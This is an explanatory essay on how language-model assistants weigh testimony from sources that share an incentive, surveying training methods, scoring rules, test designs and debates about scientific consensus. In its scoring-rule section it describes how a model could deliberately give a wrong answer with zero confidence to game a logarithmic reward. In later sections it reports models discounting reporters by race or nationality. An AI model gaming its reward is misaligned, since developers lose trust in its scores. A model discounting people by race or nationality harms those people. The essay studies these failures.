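An instruction to an assistant should therefore describe how strong the dependence between sources is, not just mention that it exists. "These reviewers all work for the company, so count them once" gives only the connection and a crude rule. It would be more useful to state how common pressure is at such companies, how often employees under pressure still complain, and whether bad employers apply more pressure. Opus and Sol handled verbal descriptions reasonably well, which suggests that rough descriptions of this kind could help, though none of these studies tested them with incentives.

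A developer could use paired gain to check such an instruction without knowing the correct probabilities. Suppose an investigator has established which of several hundred companies are good employers. The developer could ask the assistant about each company with and without the instruction, and calculate the squared error of each answer against the investigator's findings. The average difference between the two errors estimates the paired gain, although it takes more cases than a comparison with exact probabilities would. The developer would have to repeat the check for each model, and look at mixed and unanimous pages separately, because an average over both could hide a loss on one.

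## Can training teach the discount, and how would one test it?

A developer who can't rely on instructions in the prompt can train the model instead. The effects of training can carry over to prompts that give no advice about sources. Several groups have trained models to discount copied reports. Nobody seems to have published similar work on sources that share an incentive, but the work on copying shows how such training might be done and what could go wrong.

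### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, such as two nationalities for the same person. Each version appeared in a small table with a named source. Overall, the models preferred information from governments to information from newspapers, and preferred newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

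Repetition reversed these preferences. When two social media users supported one answer in separate, identical tables, all 13 models favoured it over a government's answer, an average shift of 34 percentage points. The shift was still 30 points when both tables came from the same user, but only 6 points when a single table named both users in its heading. The models responded mostly to seeing the text twice, and much less to how many people supported it.

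Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence them helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. The researchers then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, using two copies of it. The "teacher" copy never changes and reads a prompt without repetition. The "student" copy reads the same prompt both with and without a repeated table, and training pushes its answers towards the teacher's:

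$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,D(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student without repeat}) + 0.8\,D(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student with repeat})$$

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows the more they differ. The first term preserves the student's ordinary answers, and the second removes the effect of repetition. If the teacher assigns the government's answer a probability of 70%, the student should still assign it 70% after reading the other table twice.

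The training prompts used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used governments and social media users. When a government's table conflicted with an unattributed one, training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6. When nothing was repeated, they also reduced the preference for the government from 29.6 points to 21.5.

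The method needs no correct answers, which saves the expense of collecting them, but it can't train the student to judge testimony better than the teacher does. Its training examples also never include a second report that deserves extra weight, so a student could score well by ignoring every report that agrees with an earlier one, including reports from independent sources.

Training a model to resist pressure can also teach it to ignore evidence, as Yang and Yeung (2026) found in *Resist and Update*. In their test, a user disagrees with the model's answer. The disagreement counts as evidence if the prompt describes the user as reliable, and as pressure if it doesn't. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B resisted pressure 28% of the time and updated on evidence 88% of the time. After training only on examples of resistance, it resisted pressure every time, even when the wording was unfamiliar, but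 updated on evidence just 1% of the time.

Yang and Yeung's own remedy doesn't change the model's parameters. It runs the model a second time on a prompt without the pressure, then copies part of the model's internal state from that run into the original run. This handled both pressure and evidence perfectly in their main test. However, somebody has to write the version without the pressure, and Yang and Yeung acknowledge that this is hard when pressure and evidence occur in the same passage. A frightened employee's review is such a passage, because the fear can't be removed without also removing the opinion.

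### Teaching a model what counts as new evidence

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained models to ignore copied reports while still responding to new evidence. Their method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training, uses invented yes-or-no questions with exact Bayesian answers. In one of them, a valve has a 65% prior probability of being open. Ava, whose past measurements were right eight times out of ten, measures it and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it without measuring anything.

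If every level of accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, Ava's record gives her next measurement a 75% chance of being right. Her report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability from 65% to 85%. Cleo's report should not change it further. If Ben, who has been right five times out of six, had instead taken his own measurement and got the same result, the probability should have risen to 94%. A model that wrongly treated Cleo's report as a measurement as good as Ava's would also reach 94%.

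The researchers wrote each case in 14 matched versions. Some add only repeated reports (relays), some add a new measurement, and some add both. Training then minimises a sum of four penalties, or losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{invariance}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{update}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{order}}$$

The task loss compares the model's probability with the exact probability in seven of the versions. The invariance loss penalises any change in the model's log-odds when a version adds only relays or irrelevant reports. The update loss penalises any departure from the exact Bayesian change in log-odds when a new measurement arrives, even if it comes after other reports. The order loss penalises the model for giving different answers when the same measurements arrive in reverse order. The invariance loss is an average over four comparisons and the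 update loss is an average over three, so the multipliers give the individual comparisons similar weights.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini this way and compared them with copies trained on the task loss alone. After eight relays, Qwen's log-odds (natural log) had drifted by 1.01 with the task loss alone and by 0.09 with all four losses. These drifts would move a probability of 50% to 73% and 52%, respectively. Using all four losses reduced the drift by 91% for Qwen and 89% for Phi, and reduced the error in responding to new evidence by 41% and 44%.

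A model could also avoid drifting by never changing its answer. To rule this out, the researchers compared two versions of the same person's report of the same result, one a copy and the other a new measurement. They calculated a slope that is 0 if the model treats the two alike and 1 if it separates them by the right amount. The slope rose from 0.03 with the task loss alone to 0.78 with all four losses for Qwen, and from 0.07 to 0.77 for Phi. The error on single new measurements hardly changed, so the models had learned to ignore copies without ignoring everything.

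The comparison favors the method, though, because none of the seven versions in the task loss contains a relay, so the models trained on that loss alone had no training on relays. A fairer baseline would also train on the exact answers to the relay versions, which the researchers could have supplied. Without that baseline, the results show that training on relays helps, but not that all four losses are needed.

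The training carried over well to new subjects, longer chains of relays and new wording, but poorly to new numbers. With unfamiliar priors and track records, Qwen's error on new evidence was 0.87, compared with at most 0.18 in the other tests. It apparently learned how to treat the numbers it had practised on more than how to apply Bayes' theorem.

Every prompt also stated truthfully which reports were copies, which real prompts may not do. Kawada and Kellis found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing confirms the claim. A model trained to rely on such labels could be fooled by anyone able to write "measured independently" in a report.

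### Rewarding answers that rest on independent sources

Developers can also train a reward model to score another model's answers, then use the scores to train that model. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* applies this method to source independence. The researchers first examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness check. In 33% of them, the assistant cited several pages that traced back to too few independent origins. Rewarding only correctness would never discourage this.

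The reward model evaluates each answer on up to six questions in order. The first three are whether the answer cites a relevant document, whether it cites at least two, and whether those have independent origins. The rest concern how the answer handles agreement and conflict between sources. The score, from 1 to 7, depends on the first question the answer fails. After training, a small Qwen model gave the reference score 84% of the time, up from 38%.

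The researchers then used this model's scores to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from a fixed set of documents. On 512 questions, the average score from a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of the gain came from citing relevant documents at all, since the number of answers that failed the first question fell from 186 to 20. More answers therefore reached the independence question, and the number that failed it rose from 123 to 172, but the pass rate among answers that reached it also rose modestly, from 57% to 65%.

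An answer that cites forty employees, each writing from experience, might pass the independence question. The reward model would need another question to catch the shared incentive, such as whether these sources could have said the opposite without hurting their own interests.

### Training on probabilities instead of outcomes

The exact target in the valve example was the probability, 85%, rather than whether the valve was open or closed. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares these two kinds of target on a flight recommendation task. Models trained on the outputs of an optimal Bayesian model came close to Bayesian behaviour, while models trained on the true answers fell short. One plausible reason is that individual outcomes involve luck. If the right probability after ten favourable reviews is 59%, one company that turns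 out to be good doesn't show the model that it should have said 59% instead of 99%.

When nobody knows the exact probability, a model can supply its own estimate. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the prior probability of a claim and for the probability of some evidence if the claim was true and if it was false. They used Bayes' theorem to calculate the posterior each model should hold, then trained Llama 3.2 1B on the answers closest to it. Attributing an opinion to the user instead of a third party moved the model's log-odds by 1.16 before training and by 0.12 afterwards.

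Part of that gap closed in an unwelcome way. The third party's opinion had almost no effect before training, but moved the log-odds by 0.66 afterwards. Consistency also wouldn't be enough for the employee reviews, because a model that assumes employees always write freely could follow Bayes' theorem perfectly and still trust all forty reviews.

A developer who knows only the outcomes can still use a scoring rule to reward honest probabilities. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0. Lower scores are better. The table assumes many companies with ten favourable reviews each, where 59% of the companies are good employers.

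| Stated probability | Score if the employer is good | Score if it is bad | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 59% | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

This scoring rule is "proper", meaning that the correct probability gets the best average score. The model scores worse if it trusts the sources too much or too little. Without the squaring, the rule would not be proper, because an answer of 99% would get an average penalty of 0.41, lower than the 0.48 for the correct 59%. A reward that only counts correct answers has a similar fault, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it makes models overconfident.

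*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains reasoning models to give an answer and their confidence in it. The model receives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the Brier score is subtracted in both cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why a logarithmic score would be risky here, although it is also proper. A model that honestly reports 50% confidence would average −0.19 points, while one that deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. With the Brier score, the honest model averages 0.25 and the other still gets 0. The logarithmic score doesn't have this problem if the model only gives the probability of a fixed claim, such as "this company is a good employer", because the model can't choose an answer it knows is wrong.

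Good overall calibration can hide a failure to discount unanimous testimony. Suppose unanimous and mixed pages are equally common, and the company is a good employer for 59% of unanimous pages and 99.5% of mixed ones. A model that assigns a probability of 79% to every page is well calibrated overall, but its estimates are too high for unanimous pages and too low for mixed ones.

### Measuring how far the evidence moved the model

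The Brier score barely distinguishes between large errors near certainty. If the correct probability is 59%, a model that assigns 99% has an average score of 0.40 and one that assigns 99.99% has an average score of 0.41, although the second gives the reviews about a hundred times as much weight. The difference is clearer in log-odds, where the first model is off by 4.2 units and the second by 8.8.

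Log-odds also separate the effect of the evidence from the prior: subtracting a model's log-odds before it reads the reviews from its log-odds afterwards shows how much weight it gave them. Earlier work could often check only whether a model's confidence changed in the right direction. For example, *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated more confidence when evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous one, but it had no exact figure for how large the difference should have been.

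*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* has that figure. For a predictor like the one described earlier, which is right with probability *r* on questions with four options, the log-odds of the option it picks should shift by

$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

The shift is zero at 25% and negative below that. Raising the stated reliability from 5% to 95% should increase it by 5.89 units, but it rose by only 1.46 for the Qwen model and 0.40 for the Gemma model. Both models trusted useless predictors and hardly distinguished good predictors from bad ones. Training them to be more sceptical in general might correct the first error but not the second.

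Both models could move away from an option when the prompt was direct enough. When a professor said the answer was *not* a given option, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. But when "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" recommended an option, its log-odds rose by about 0.44 in both models.

Training may contribute to this habit. In the same paper, the researchers taught a small artificial model that hints from one source were informative and hints from another were worthless. They then rewarded it for choosing the suggested answer, whichever source the hint came from. The model began to follow the worthless source too, though it still responded more to the informative one. The researchers can't tell whether Qwen and Gemma acquired the habit this way, but the experiment is a reason to check how a reward changes a model's response to weak sources as well as strong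 ones.

### A proposal for shared incentives

The same approach could cover shared incentives, although nobody is known to have tested it. Two existing projects come close. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model judges which of two urns a chip came from, partly from the word of a reporter who tells the truth 80% of the time. The model isn't told that figure, but there is only one reporter. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trains the persuading model and leaves the listener unchanged, whereas here the listener is the one that needs training.

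A generator for employee reviews would first choose at random whether an invented company is a good employer, then whether its employees are under pressure, with a probability that may differ between good and bad employers. Next it would draw each review as favourable or unfavourable and have a language model write the text. The assistant would see the reviews and some information about the workplace, but not the company's quality or whether its employees were under pressure. Since all the generator's probabilities are known, the two-state model gives the exact posterior, which can serve as the target for training the assistant.

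The losses designed for copies would need to change. A copy should leave the assistant's confidence unchanged, but another favourable review from people who may be frightened can lower it. With the earlier figures, confidence should fall from 73% after three favourable reviews to 59% after ten, but an invariance loss would teach the assistant to stay at 73%. The teacher in Schuster and colleagues' method wouldn't help either, because removing reviews from the page doesn't reveal the right answer for the full page. The exact change in log-odds would have to replace both.

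The generator could still usefully produce matched versions that keep the ten favourable reviews word for word and change only the reviewers' circumstances. The right probability is 59% if all ten answer to one manager and may share a single pressure, and 99.8% if they work in separate branches whose pressures are independent. An assistant that learned to distrust employees in general would get the second version wrong.

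The generator also has to vary its figures widely and state them in the prompt. If pressure were always 20% likely, the assistant could memorise the resulting answers. Huang and colleagues got poor results with new numbers, which suggests that memorisation is a serious risk even when the figures vary.

### Crossing the conditions in a test

A test of the trained assistant should vary four things independently: whether the reviews are unanimous or mixed, whether the reviewers' incentives are shared or opposed, whether the prompt states the pressure or only implies it, and whether the claim is true or false. That makes 16 combinations. A group of reviewers with nothing to gain or lose provides the control.

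In the opposed-incentives case, five of the ten reviewers are employees who may be under pressure to praise the company. The other five belong to a group that may be under pressure to criticise it, such as former employees who now work for a rival. Each pressure has a 20% chance of being active and, when active, determines what everyone in its group writes. The other figures come from the two-state model, with a 50% prior. The mixed page in this case has one complaint from each group.

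| Reviewers | Ten favourable reviews | Eight favourable, two complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 99.99% | 99.5% |
| Shared incentive to praise | 59% | 99.5% |
| Opposed incentives | 99.7% | 99.5% |

Only one of the six pages should be heavily discounted. An assistant that distrusts everyone with a stake would also discount the other three pages by reviewers with incentives, but it would still score well on a test that used only unanimous employees. Praise from people with a reason to criticise is especially strong evidence, because their incentives can't explain it.

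Existing tests leave out parts of this design. Pradhan and Goley varied how many other sources agreed with a doubtful analyst. They excluded unanimous cases, which matter most here, from their analysis of how presentation and consensus interact, because there was no disagreement for the presentation to influence. Yang and Yeung independently varied truth, source reliability and the wording of the pressure, including reliable sources who were wrong and unreliable ones who were right, but each test had a single user instead of a group.

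In the stated condition, the model could be told that managers read every review and have fired critics. In the implied condition, it could be told only that reviews appear on the company's internal website under the employee's name. A model that discounts the reviews only in the stated condition can use an incentive it is told about but cannot spot one itself. Unless the prompt in the implied condition gives the rate at which such workplaces punish critics, there is no exact answer, and the test can check only the direction of the change.

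A test can vary whether the claim is true to check if the assistant is judging the sources or relying on what it already knows. If it rejects false claims and accepts true ones when the reviews are identical, it isn't responding to the incentives. Using invented companies instead of real ones avoids most of this problem.

Using equal numbers of true and false claims would distort the scores. Ten neutral reviewers would all praise a bad employer only about once for every 18,000 times they all praised a good one. If half the pages with unanimous praise in the test were about bad employers, an assistant that correctly gave a 99.99% probability that the employer was good would look badly overconfident. The tester should compare the answers with the exact posterior, or weight each page by how often the generator would produce it.

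The results should include the signed average log-odds error for each combination, since excessive trust on one page and excessive suspicion on another could cancel out in an overall average. The tester can measure what the training changed with the paired gain from *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, comparing the trained and untrained models instead of two prompts.

### Real labels and transfer

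The generator's answers are exact only under its own assumptions. If real employees under pressure complain more often than the simulated ones, training would teach the assistant the wrong discount. A developer eventually has to compare the generator's answers with real cases.

Some of the best labels come from medicine, because the Food and Drug Administration's files include disappointing trials that the journals left out. A developer can also check fans' predictions against match results, and analysts' forecasts against later earnings. Employers are harder to label, since no official record lists the good ones. The developer could instead ask the assistant to predict something measurable, such as the share of staff who report unpaid overtime in a survey that lets them deny having complained. The developer would have to choose the companies at random, because inspectors and journalists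 tend to go where they already suspect trouble.

About 370 companies with unanimous pages would be enough to estimate the share that are good employers to within five percentage points. A set that size is practical for a test but small for training, so it makes sense to train on generated cases and keep the real ones for testing. The assistant may recognise well-known companies, so the developer should remove names and other identifying details.

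The evidence on whether synthetic training transfers is encouraging but limited. Atwell and colleagues describe work by Qiu and colleagues in which models trained on an optimal Bayesian model's predictions seemed to improve on more than the task they had practised. The source preferences in *Whose Facts Win?* persisted despite repetition, even for kinds of source absent from the training. In the Tencent study, reward models were 13 to 20 percentage points more accurate when trained on constructed cases than when trained on a model's ordinary answers, which rarely contained the harder situations. But the test cases came from the same construction process, which gave the constructed data an advantage.

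Most of this work used small models and short, simple prompts. A real review page doesn't list the probability that staff are afraid, so even an assistant that had mastered the generator would have to estimate it from hints. The habit of asking whether the sources could have said otherwise may therefore transfer more easily than the ability to apply the right discount.

A developer could test whether an assistant has learned to discount shared incentives by using kinds of incentive left out of its training. An assistant trained only on testimony from employees could be tested on ten reviews by fans of a band, or ten studies funded by one manufacturer. The test should also include employees who have nothing to fear, such as retirees with secure pensions. If the assistant discounts the retired employees and trusts the fans, it has learned to distrust the word "employee" rather than to recognize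 shared incentives.

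## When is discounting a mistake, and which evidence survives it?

Models can become too distrustful. The strongest models became less accurate when told to count each source once, and GPT-4o-mini flagged many sound deals when it had a company's sales records to check.

### Insiders, motives and critics

Insiders often know the most, so a rule that favours disinterested sources may favour ignorant ones. A customer, for example, can't see whether the staff work unpaid overtime. In the two-state model, one employee's favourable review has a likelihood ratio of 1.91, even with a 20% chance of pressure. Suppose customers write honestly but see so little that 55% of them would praise a good employer and 45% would praise a bad one. A customer's praise then has a ratio of only 1.2, so the employee is the better source. But when forty employees all give favourable reviews, their combined ratio is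 almost exactly 1, which makes their praise weaker evidence than one customer's.

A claim can be true even if the people making it have a motive to say it. Good employers have nervous employees too, and rejecting a claim because of who made it is a well-known fallacy. But discounting testimony means giving it less weight, not rejecting the claim. In the two-state model, unanimous praise never takes confidence that the employer is good below its starting point unless bad employers are more likely to apply pressure. Independent evidence for the claim, such as a labour inspector's report, keeps its full weight even if the company quotes it.

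An incentive alone shouldn't disqualify a source, because almost everyone has one, including critics and competitors. If it did, hardly any sources would be left, and readers could disqualify whichever ones they disliked. The discount should depend on how strong the incentive is, which way it pushes, and how many sources share it. Ten reviewers with separate pressures can provide strong evidence even when ten who share the same pressure provide very little. Critics need the same scrutiny, since some hotels seem to have posted fake complaints about their neighbours, and such complaints are no better as evidence than paid praise.

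### Grants and the scientific consensus

People who reject the scientific consensus on climate change often use similar reasoning. They argue that climate scientists depend on grants, and that anyone who found nothing to worry about would lose funding and the goodwill of colleagues. They conclude that the scientists' agreement is no better evidence than the agreement of forty employees who fear their manager.

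Whether the comparison holds depends on what best explains the agreement. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* describes the philosopher Aviezer Tucker's three conditions for attributing a consensus to knowledge: nobody coerced the members, the group is large, and it is too mixed for a shared interest or bias to explain the agreement. Soviet scientists' agreement on Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation fails the first condition, because dissenters risked the Gulag. *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (Godfrey, 2025) quotes Tucker's example of a group that is too small: a professor, her assistant, a former student and a colleague who needs her vote to get tenure. Tucker thinks that hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions are usually enough.

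Miller considers these conditions too weak, because different biases can lead different people to the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Three largely unrelated influences favoured this mistaken view. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers, and accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to promote a one-time antibiotic cure when patients were taking antacids continuously.

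Miller therefore proposes different conditions. The members should share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by the claim, several kinds of evidence should appear to support it, and the group should be socially diverse. To show why diversity matters, Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by studies of patients and chemical studies of smoke. Tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for all the studies. The variety of the evidence is no longer reassuring, because one interest could have shaped all of it. Similarly, when forty employees each praise a different thing about their company, a shared interest could have shaped all their praise.

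The climate consensus meets these conditions much better. Many governments fund the research, including Norway's, which earns a great deal from oil, so no single funder's interest could easily explain the agreement. Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* describes climate scientists as a diverse community who disagree about many related issues. It also cites a study of journal abstracts that took a position on whether humans are warming the climate. Of these, 97.1% agreed that they are, 1.9% rejected the claim and 1.0% were uncertain. Dissenters could evidently publish, which Lysenko's critics could not do safely.

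Several lines of evidence also support the conclusion. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, summarises Naomi Oreskes's argument that the theory of human-caused warming has made successful predictions, survived attempts to refute it and drawn support from different types of evidence. For example, the upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause and a brighter sun would not. Grants may influence how scientists word their conclusions, but they don't explain this pattern well. Miller notes that this kind of argument has a limit, because a reader who can judge the evidence directly no longer needs the consensus. An assistant may be able to judge it, but most of its users have to rely on the social conditions.

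Scientists can also gain a lot by overturning an accepted result. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria that cause ulcers and cured himself with antibiotics, and he and Robin Warren won the 2005 Nobel Prize in Medicine for their work on the bacteria. No employee can expect a comparable reward for proving the other thirty-nine reviewers wrong. But the ulcer consensus lasted about thirty years despite that incentive, so such rewards may correct mistakes only slowly.

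Scientists sometimes agree in public for reasons other than evidence, and the argument about grants is correct on this point. Miller describes a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe levels of radiation, partly because they feared physicists would claim the subject if geneticists seemed divided. A count of what researchers publish individually is therefore better evidence than a joint statement.

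### Why a little dissent can help

Dellsén argues that 97% agreement may be stronger evidence than 100%, for much the same reason that a single complaint made the page of employee reviews more convincing. In one example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. There is a 1% chance of groupthink, in which nearly all the other 49 follow the majority. Otherwise, each of the 49 judges independently, with a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Support for the theory is greatest when 95 experts accept it. If all 100 do, the support is only about as strong as when 86 do.

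Dellsén also derives a more general condition. Assume that independent experts would almost never reach wide agreement on a false theory. Then a consensus with some dissent (*C*) is stronger evidence than unanimity (*U*) if

$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{true, no groupthink})}{P(U \mid \text{true, no groupthink})} > \frac{P(C \mid \text{groupthink})}{P(U \mid \text{groupthink})}$$

In the example, the left side is about 32 when *C* means that 95 experts accept the theory, because 49 independent experts who are each right 90% of the time will rarely all be right. Unanimity would be stronger evidence than 95 acceptances only if groupthink were more than 32 times as likely to produce 95 acceptances as to produce 100.

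The argument doesn't apply to questions that experts are unlikely to get wrong, such as the shape of the Earth. It is also weaker in a field where a few mavericks always dissent, however strong the pressure. The right-hand side is then larger, and their dissent is weaker evidence of whether the others are thinking for themselves.

### Would they say it anyway?

An assistant can ask how likely a source would be to make a given statement if it were false. Even a source with a strong incentive would be unlikely to offer some kinds of evidence if the claim were false.

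One kind of evidence that survives discounting is a statement against the speaker's own interest. Suppose frightened employees mention unpaid overtime in 2% of their reviews if the company has it, and in 0.1% if it doesn't. A review that mentions unpaid overtime is then 20 times as likely if the company has it, while a review that leaves it out is only 1.02 times as likely if the company doesn't. But the reader has to judge the speaker's interest correctly. An employee who has already accepted another job risks little by complaining, and a company may admit a small fault to make its other claims more believable.

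Former employees no longer have a manager to fear, but they are not a random sample, because contented people are more likely to stay. Suppose 70% of people who leave a bad employer criticise it, 40% of people who leave a good one do, and the rest praise it. A complaint is then 1.75 times as likely if the employer is bad, while praise is twice as likely if the employer is good. So praise from a former employee is slightly stronger evidence than a complaint.

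Agreement between people with opposed incentives also remains good evidence, but opponents sometimes want the same answer, as the ulcer case suggests. A factory's union and managers may both praise its safety record if a bad report would close the factory.

Details that a reader can check are riskier to invent than vague praise. Anyone who reads the contract could catch an employee who falsely writes that the company pays time and a half for overtime, but nobody can check that it "values its people". The risk deters lying only if someone is likely to look, and it doesn't stop an employee from reporting only the true details that flatter the company.

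A company can also make a commitment that would be expensive if its claims were false. Suppose it promises $5,000 to any employee who has to work an unpaid weekend. The promise costs nothing if nobody has to, but $500,000 a year if a hundred people do. Bad employers are therefore less likely to make it, unless they expect their staff to be too frightened to claim the money. The promise also covers only weekends, so a company could keep it while treating people badly on weekdays.

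Track records are the closest thing to direct evidence of a source's reliability, because they include occasions when the claim turned out to be false. If a recruiter assured ten earlier applicants that nobody works weekends, and five of them ended up working weekends, the same assurance gives the eleventh no reason to believe it. But a good record may not carry over to a question with higher stakes. A reviewer who is accurate about most blenders may still be unreliable about one whose maker offers a refund.

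### Rewarding honesty when nobody knows the answer

Economists have designed scoring rules that reward honest answers even when nobody can check them. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. Besides a reward for accurate predictions, each person receives a bonus:

$$\text{bonus} = \log\frac{\text{actual share giving that answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

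Suppose 30% of employees report unpaid overtime, but employees predicted 20% on average (the method uses a geometric mean). Those who reported it get a bonus of log 1.5, or about 0.41, and those who denied it lose about 0.13. The method relies on people treating their own experience as a clue to other people's. Someone who works unpaid overtime tends to think it is more common than their colleagues do, so they should expect the group to underestimate it. In theory, honest answers then earn the highest expected score, as long as the group is large, its members start from the same assumptions and everyone else is honest.

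A few dollars won't persuade people to be honest if they could lose their jobs for it. Suppose all employees deny working unpaid overtime and predict that everyone else will deny it too. The share who deny it matches the predicted share, so everyone gets a bonus of zero and a perfect prediction score, whether or not they worked the overtime.

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, adapt a related method to web pages, whose authors want attention. To score a page, their system summarises the other pages and splits the summary into separate claims. A language model then records whether each page supports or contradicts each claim, or doesn't address it. If two pages address every claim, their score is

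$$\text{agreement on the same claim} - \text{agreement across different claims}$$

The second term removes agreement that has nothing to do with the content of the claims. Two pages that support every claim agree on all of them, but their positions also match when the system compares one page's position on pay with the other's on holidays, so their score is zero. The system averages each page's scores against all the others, drops the pages below a cutoff and writes a new summary from the rest.

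In the main tests, four sources paraphrased the right answer, one gave it briefly, and two gave a wrong one. The system raised the share of correct summaries from 25% to 72% on one set of questions and from 16% to 77% on another. A method that kept only the claims most sources supported reached 39% and 38%. Four added sources that contradicted every claim scored close to zero. These tests suited the system because the good sources agreed by design and outnumbered the deceptive ones.

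The supporting proofs assume that sources are conditionally independent, so a shared incentive can defeat the method. Suppose forty frightened employees and one candid former employee have each written a page. The system judges the former employee on claims from the employees' pages, which are all favourable and which the employees all support. If the former employee supports 60% of these claims, the employees and the former employee agree 60% of the time on the same claim and 60% of the time across different claims. Because the two rates are equal, the score is zero, as it would be at any other percentage.

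The employees respond to a different list of claims, which includes the former employee's criticisms. They support the favourable claims and deny the criticisms, whether or not the claims are true. If half of the claims are criticisms, two employees always give the same answer to the same claim, but their answers to different claims match only about half the time, so they score about 0.5 against each other. This is the highest score the method can be expected to give. With the cutoff of 0.06 that Jiang and colleagues used, the system would drop the only candid page and keep the other forty. The four hostile sources in their test contradicted everything, so they couldn't benefit in this way.

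### When models distrust the wrong people

Language models sometimes ignore people for reasons unrelated to incentives. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* also varied how the prompt described the reporter in its urn experiment. The model rated the reporter's reliability, with 0.5 meaning that the report carried no information. At its higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Luna chose exactly 0.5 for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white, although the evidence was the same.

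When Luna did assess a reporter, it trusted Black reporters slightly more (0.85 versus 0.81), so an audit that left out the 0.5 answers would have missed the problem. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Terra ignored white reporters somewhat more often than Black ones, and Claude Opus 5 never ignored anyone.

Warnings made matters worse. At its lower reasoning setting, Luna ignored 34% of Black reporters and 13% of white reporters. Adding a sentence saying that reports are not always accurate raised those shares to 72% and 37%. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, Luna ignored between 63% and 93% of every group, including reporters with no description.

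Giving the models a track record worked better. Over twelve rounds, the researchers scored each model's reliability estimates and showed it whether each report had been true. By the last rounds, the difference in trust between Black and white reporters was below 0.02 in four of the five model configurations. Scoring without revealing the truth made Luna ignore nearly every reporter. This remedy is easier to apply in training than in use, because an assistant reading reviews seldom learns which ones were true.

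Models can also wrongly discount statements that go against the speaker's incentives. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Germani and Spitale, in which four AI systems agreed less with policy statements attributed to "a person from China". In one case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to share their government's position. But someone who supports independence despite pressure to oppose it is more likely to be sincere. That doesn't make the statement correct, but the speaker's nationality was no reason to reject it.

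There is little good evidence on whether models can tell helpful teaching from persuasion. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, prompted older models to consider a language teacher's motives. The models then gave a deliberate correction much less weight than a translation the teacher had revealed by accident, even when teacher and student had the same goal. They count this as an improvement, but it looks more like over-discounting, because a teacher who shares the student's goal has good reason to correct the student accurately.

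### What to tell the person with the job offer

The assistant still has to answer the user who asked whether the company is a good employer. It has forty favourable reviews from current employees and no complaints. Starting from 50%, the two-state model gives about 50% if pressure is equally common at good and bad employers and leaves no information in the reviews. It gives 70% if a little information gets through, and about 20% if bad employers apply much more pressure. An assistant that doesn't know which of these applies should stay close to 50%. It could answer like this:

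> I'd put the chance that this is a good employer at about 50%, roughly what I'd have said before reading the reviews. All forty are favourable, but they come from current employees, who may worry about a manager reading them, so a bad company's page could easily look the same. That doesn't mean anyone is lying or that the company is bad. The reviews are more useful for specific points you can check in your contract, such as flexible hours. Before you decide, it would help to talk to three people who left in the past year, chosen by you rather than the company. I'd go up to about 90% if all three speak well of it, and drop to about 15% if all three criticise it. You could also ask the company how many people left last year. I'd be more doubtful if it wouldn't tell you.

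The 90% and 15% are calculated from the earlier rates for people who leave good and bad employers, assuming the three speak independently. Real rates may differ, but three people who are free to talk should still change the answer more than forty who may not be.

The initial 50% is also an assumption. If the assistant had data showing that 80% of similar companies were good employers, it should answer about 80%, because the reviews barely change the estimate. A credible report that this company had fired someone over a bad review would justify a lower figure.
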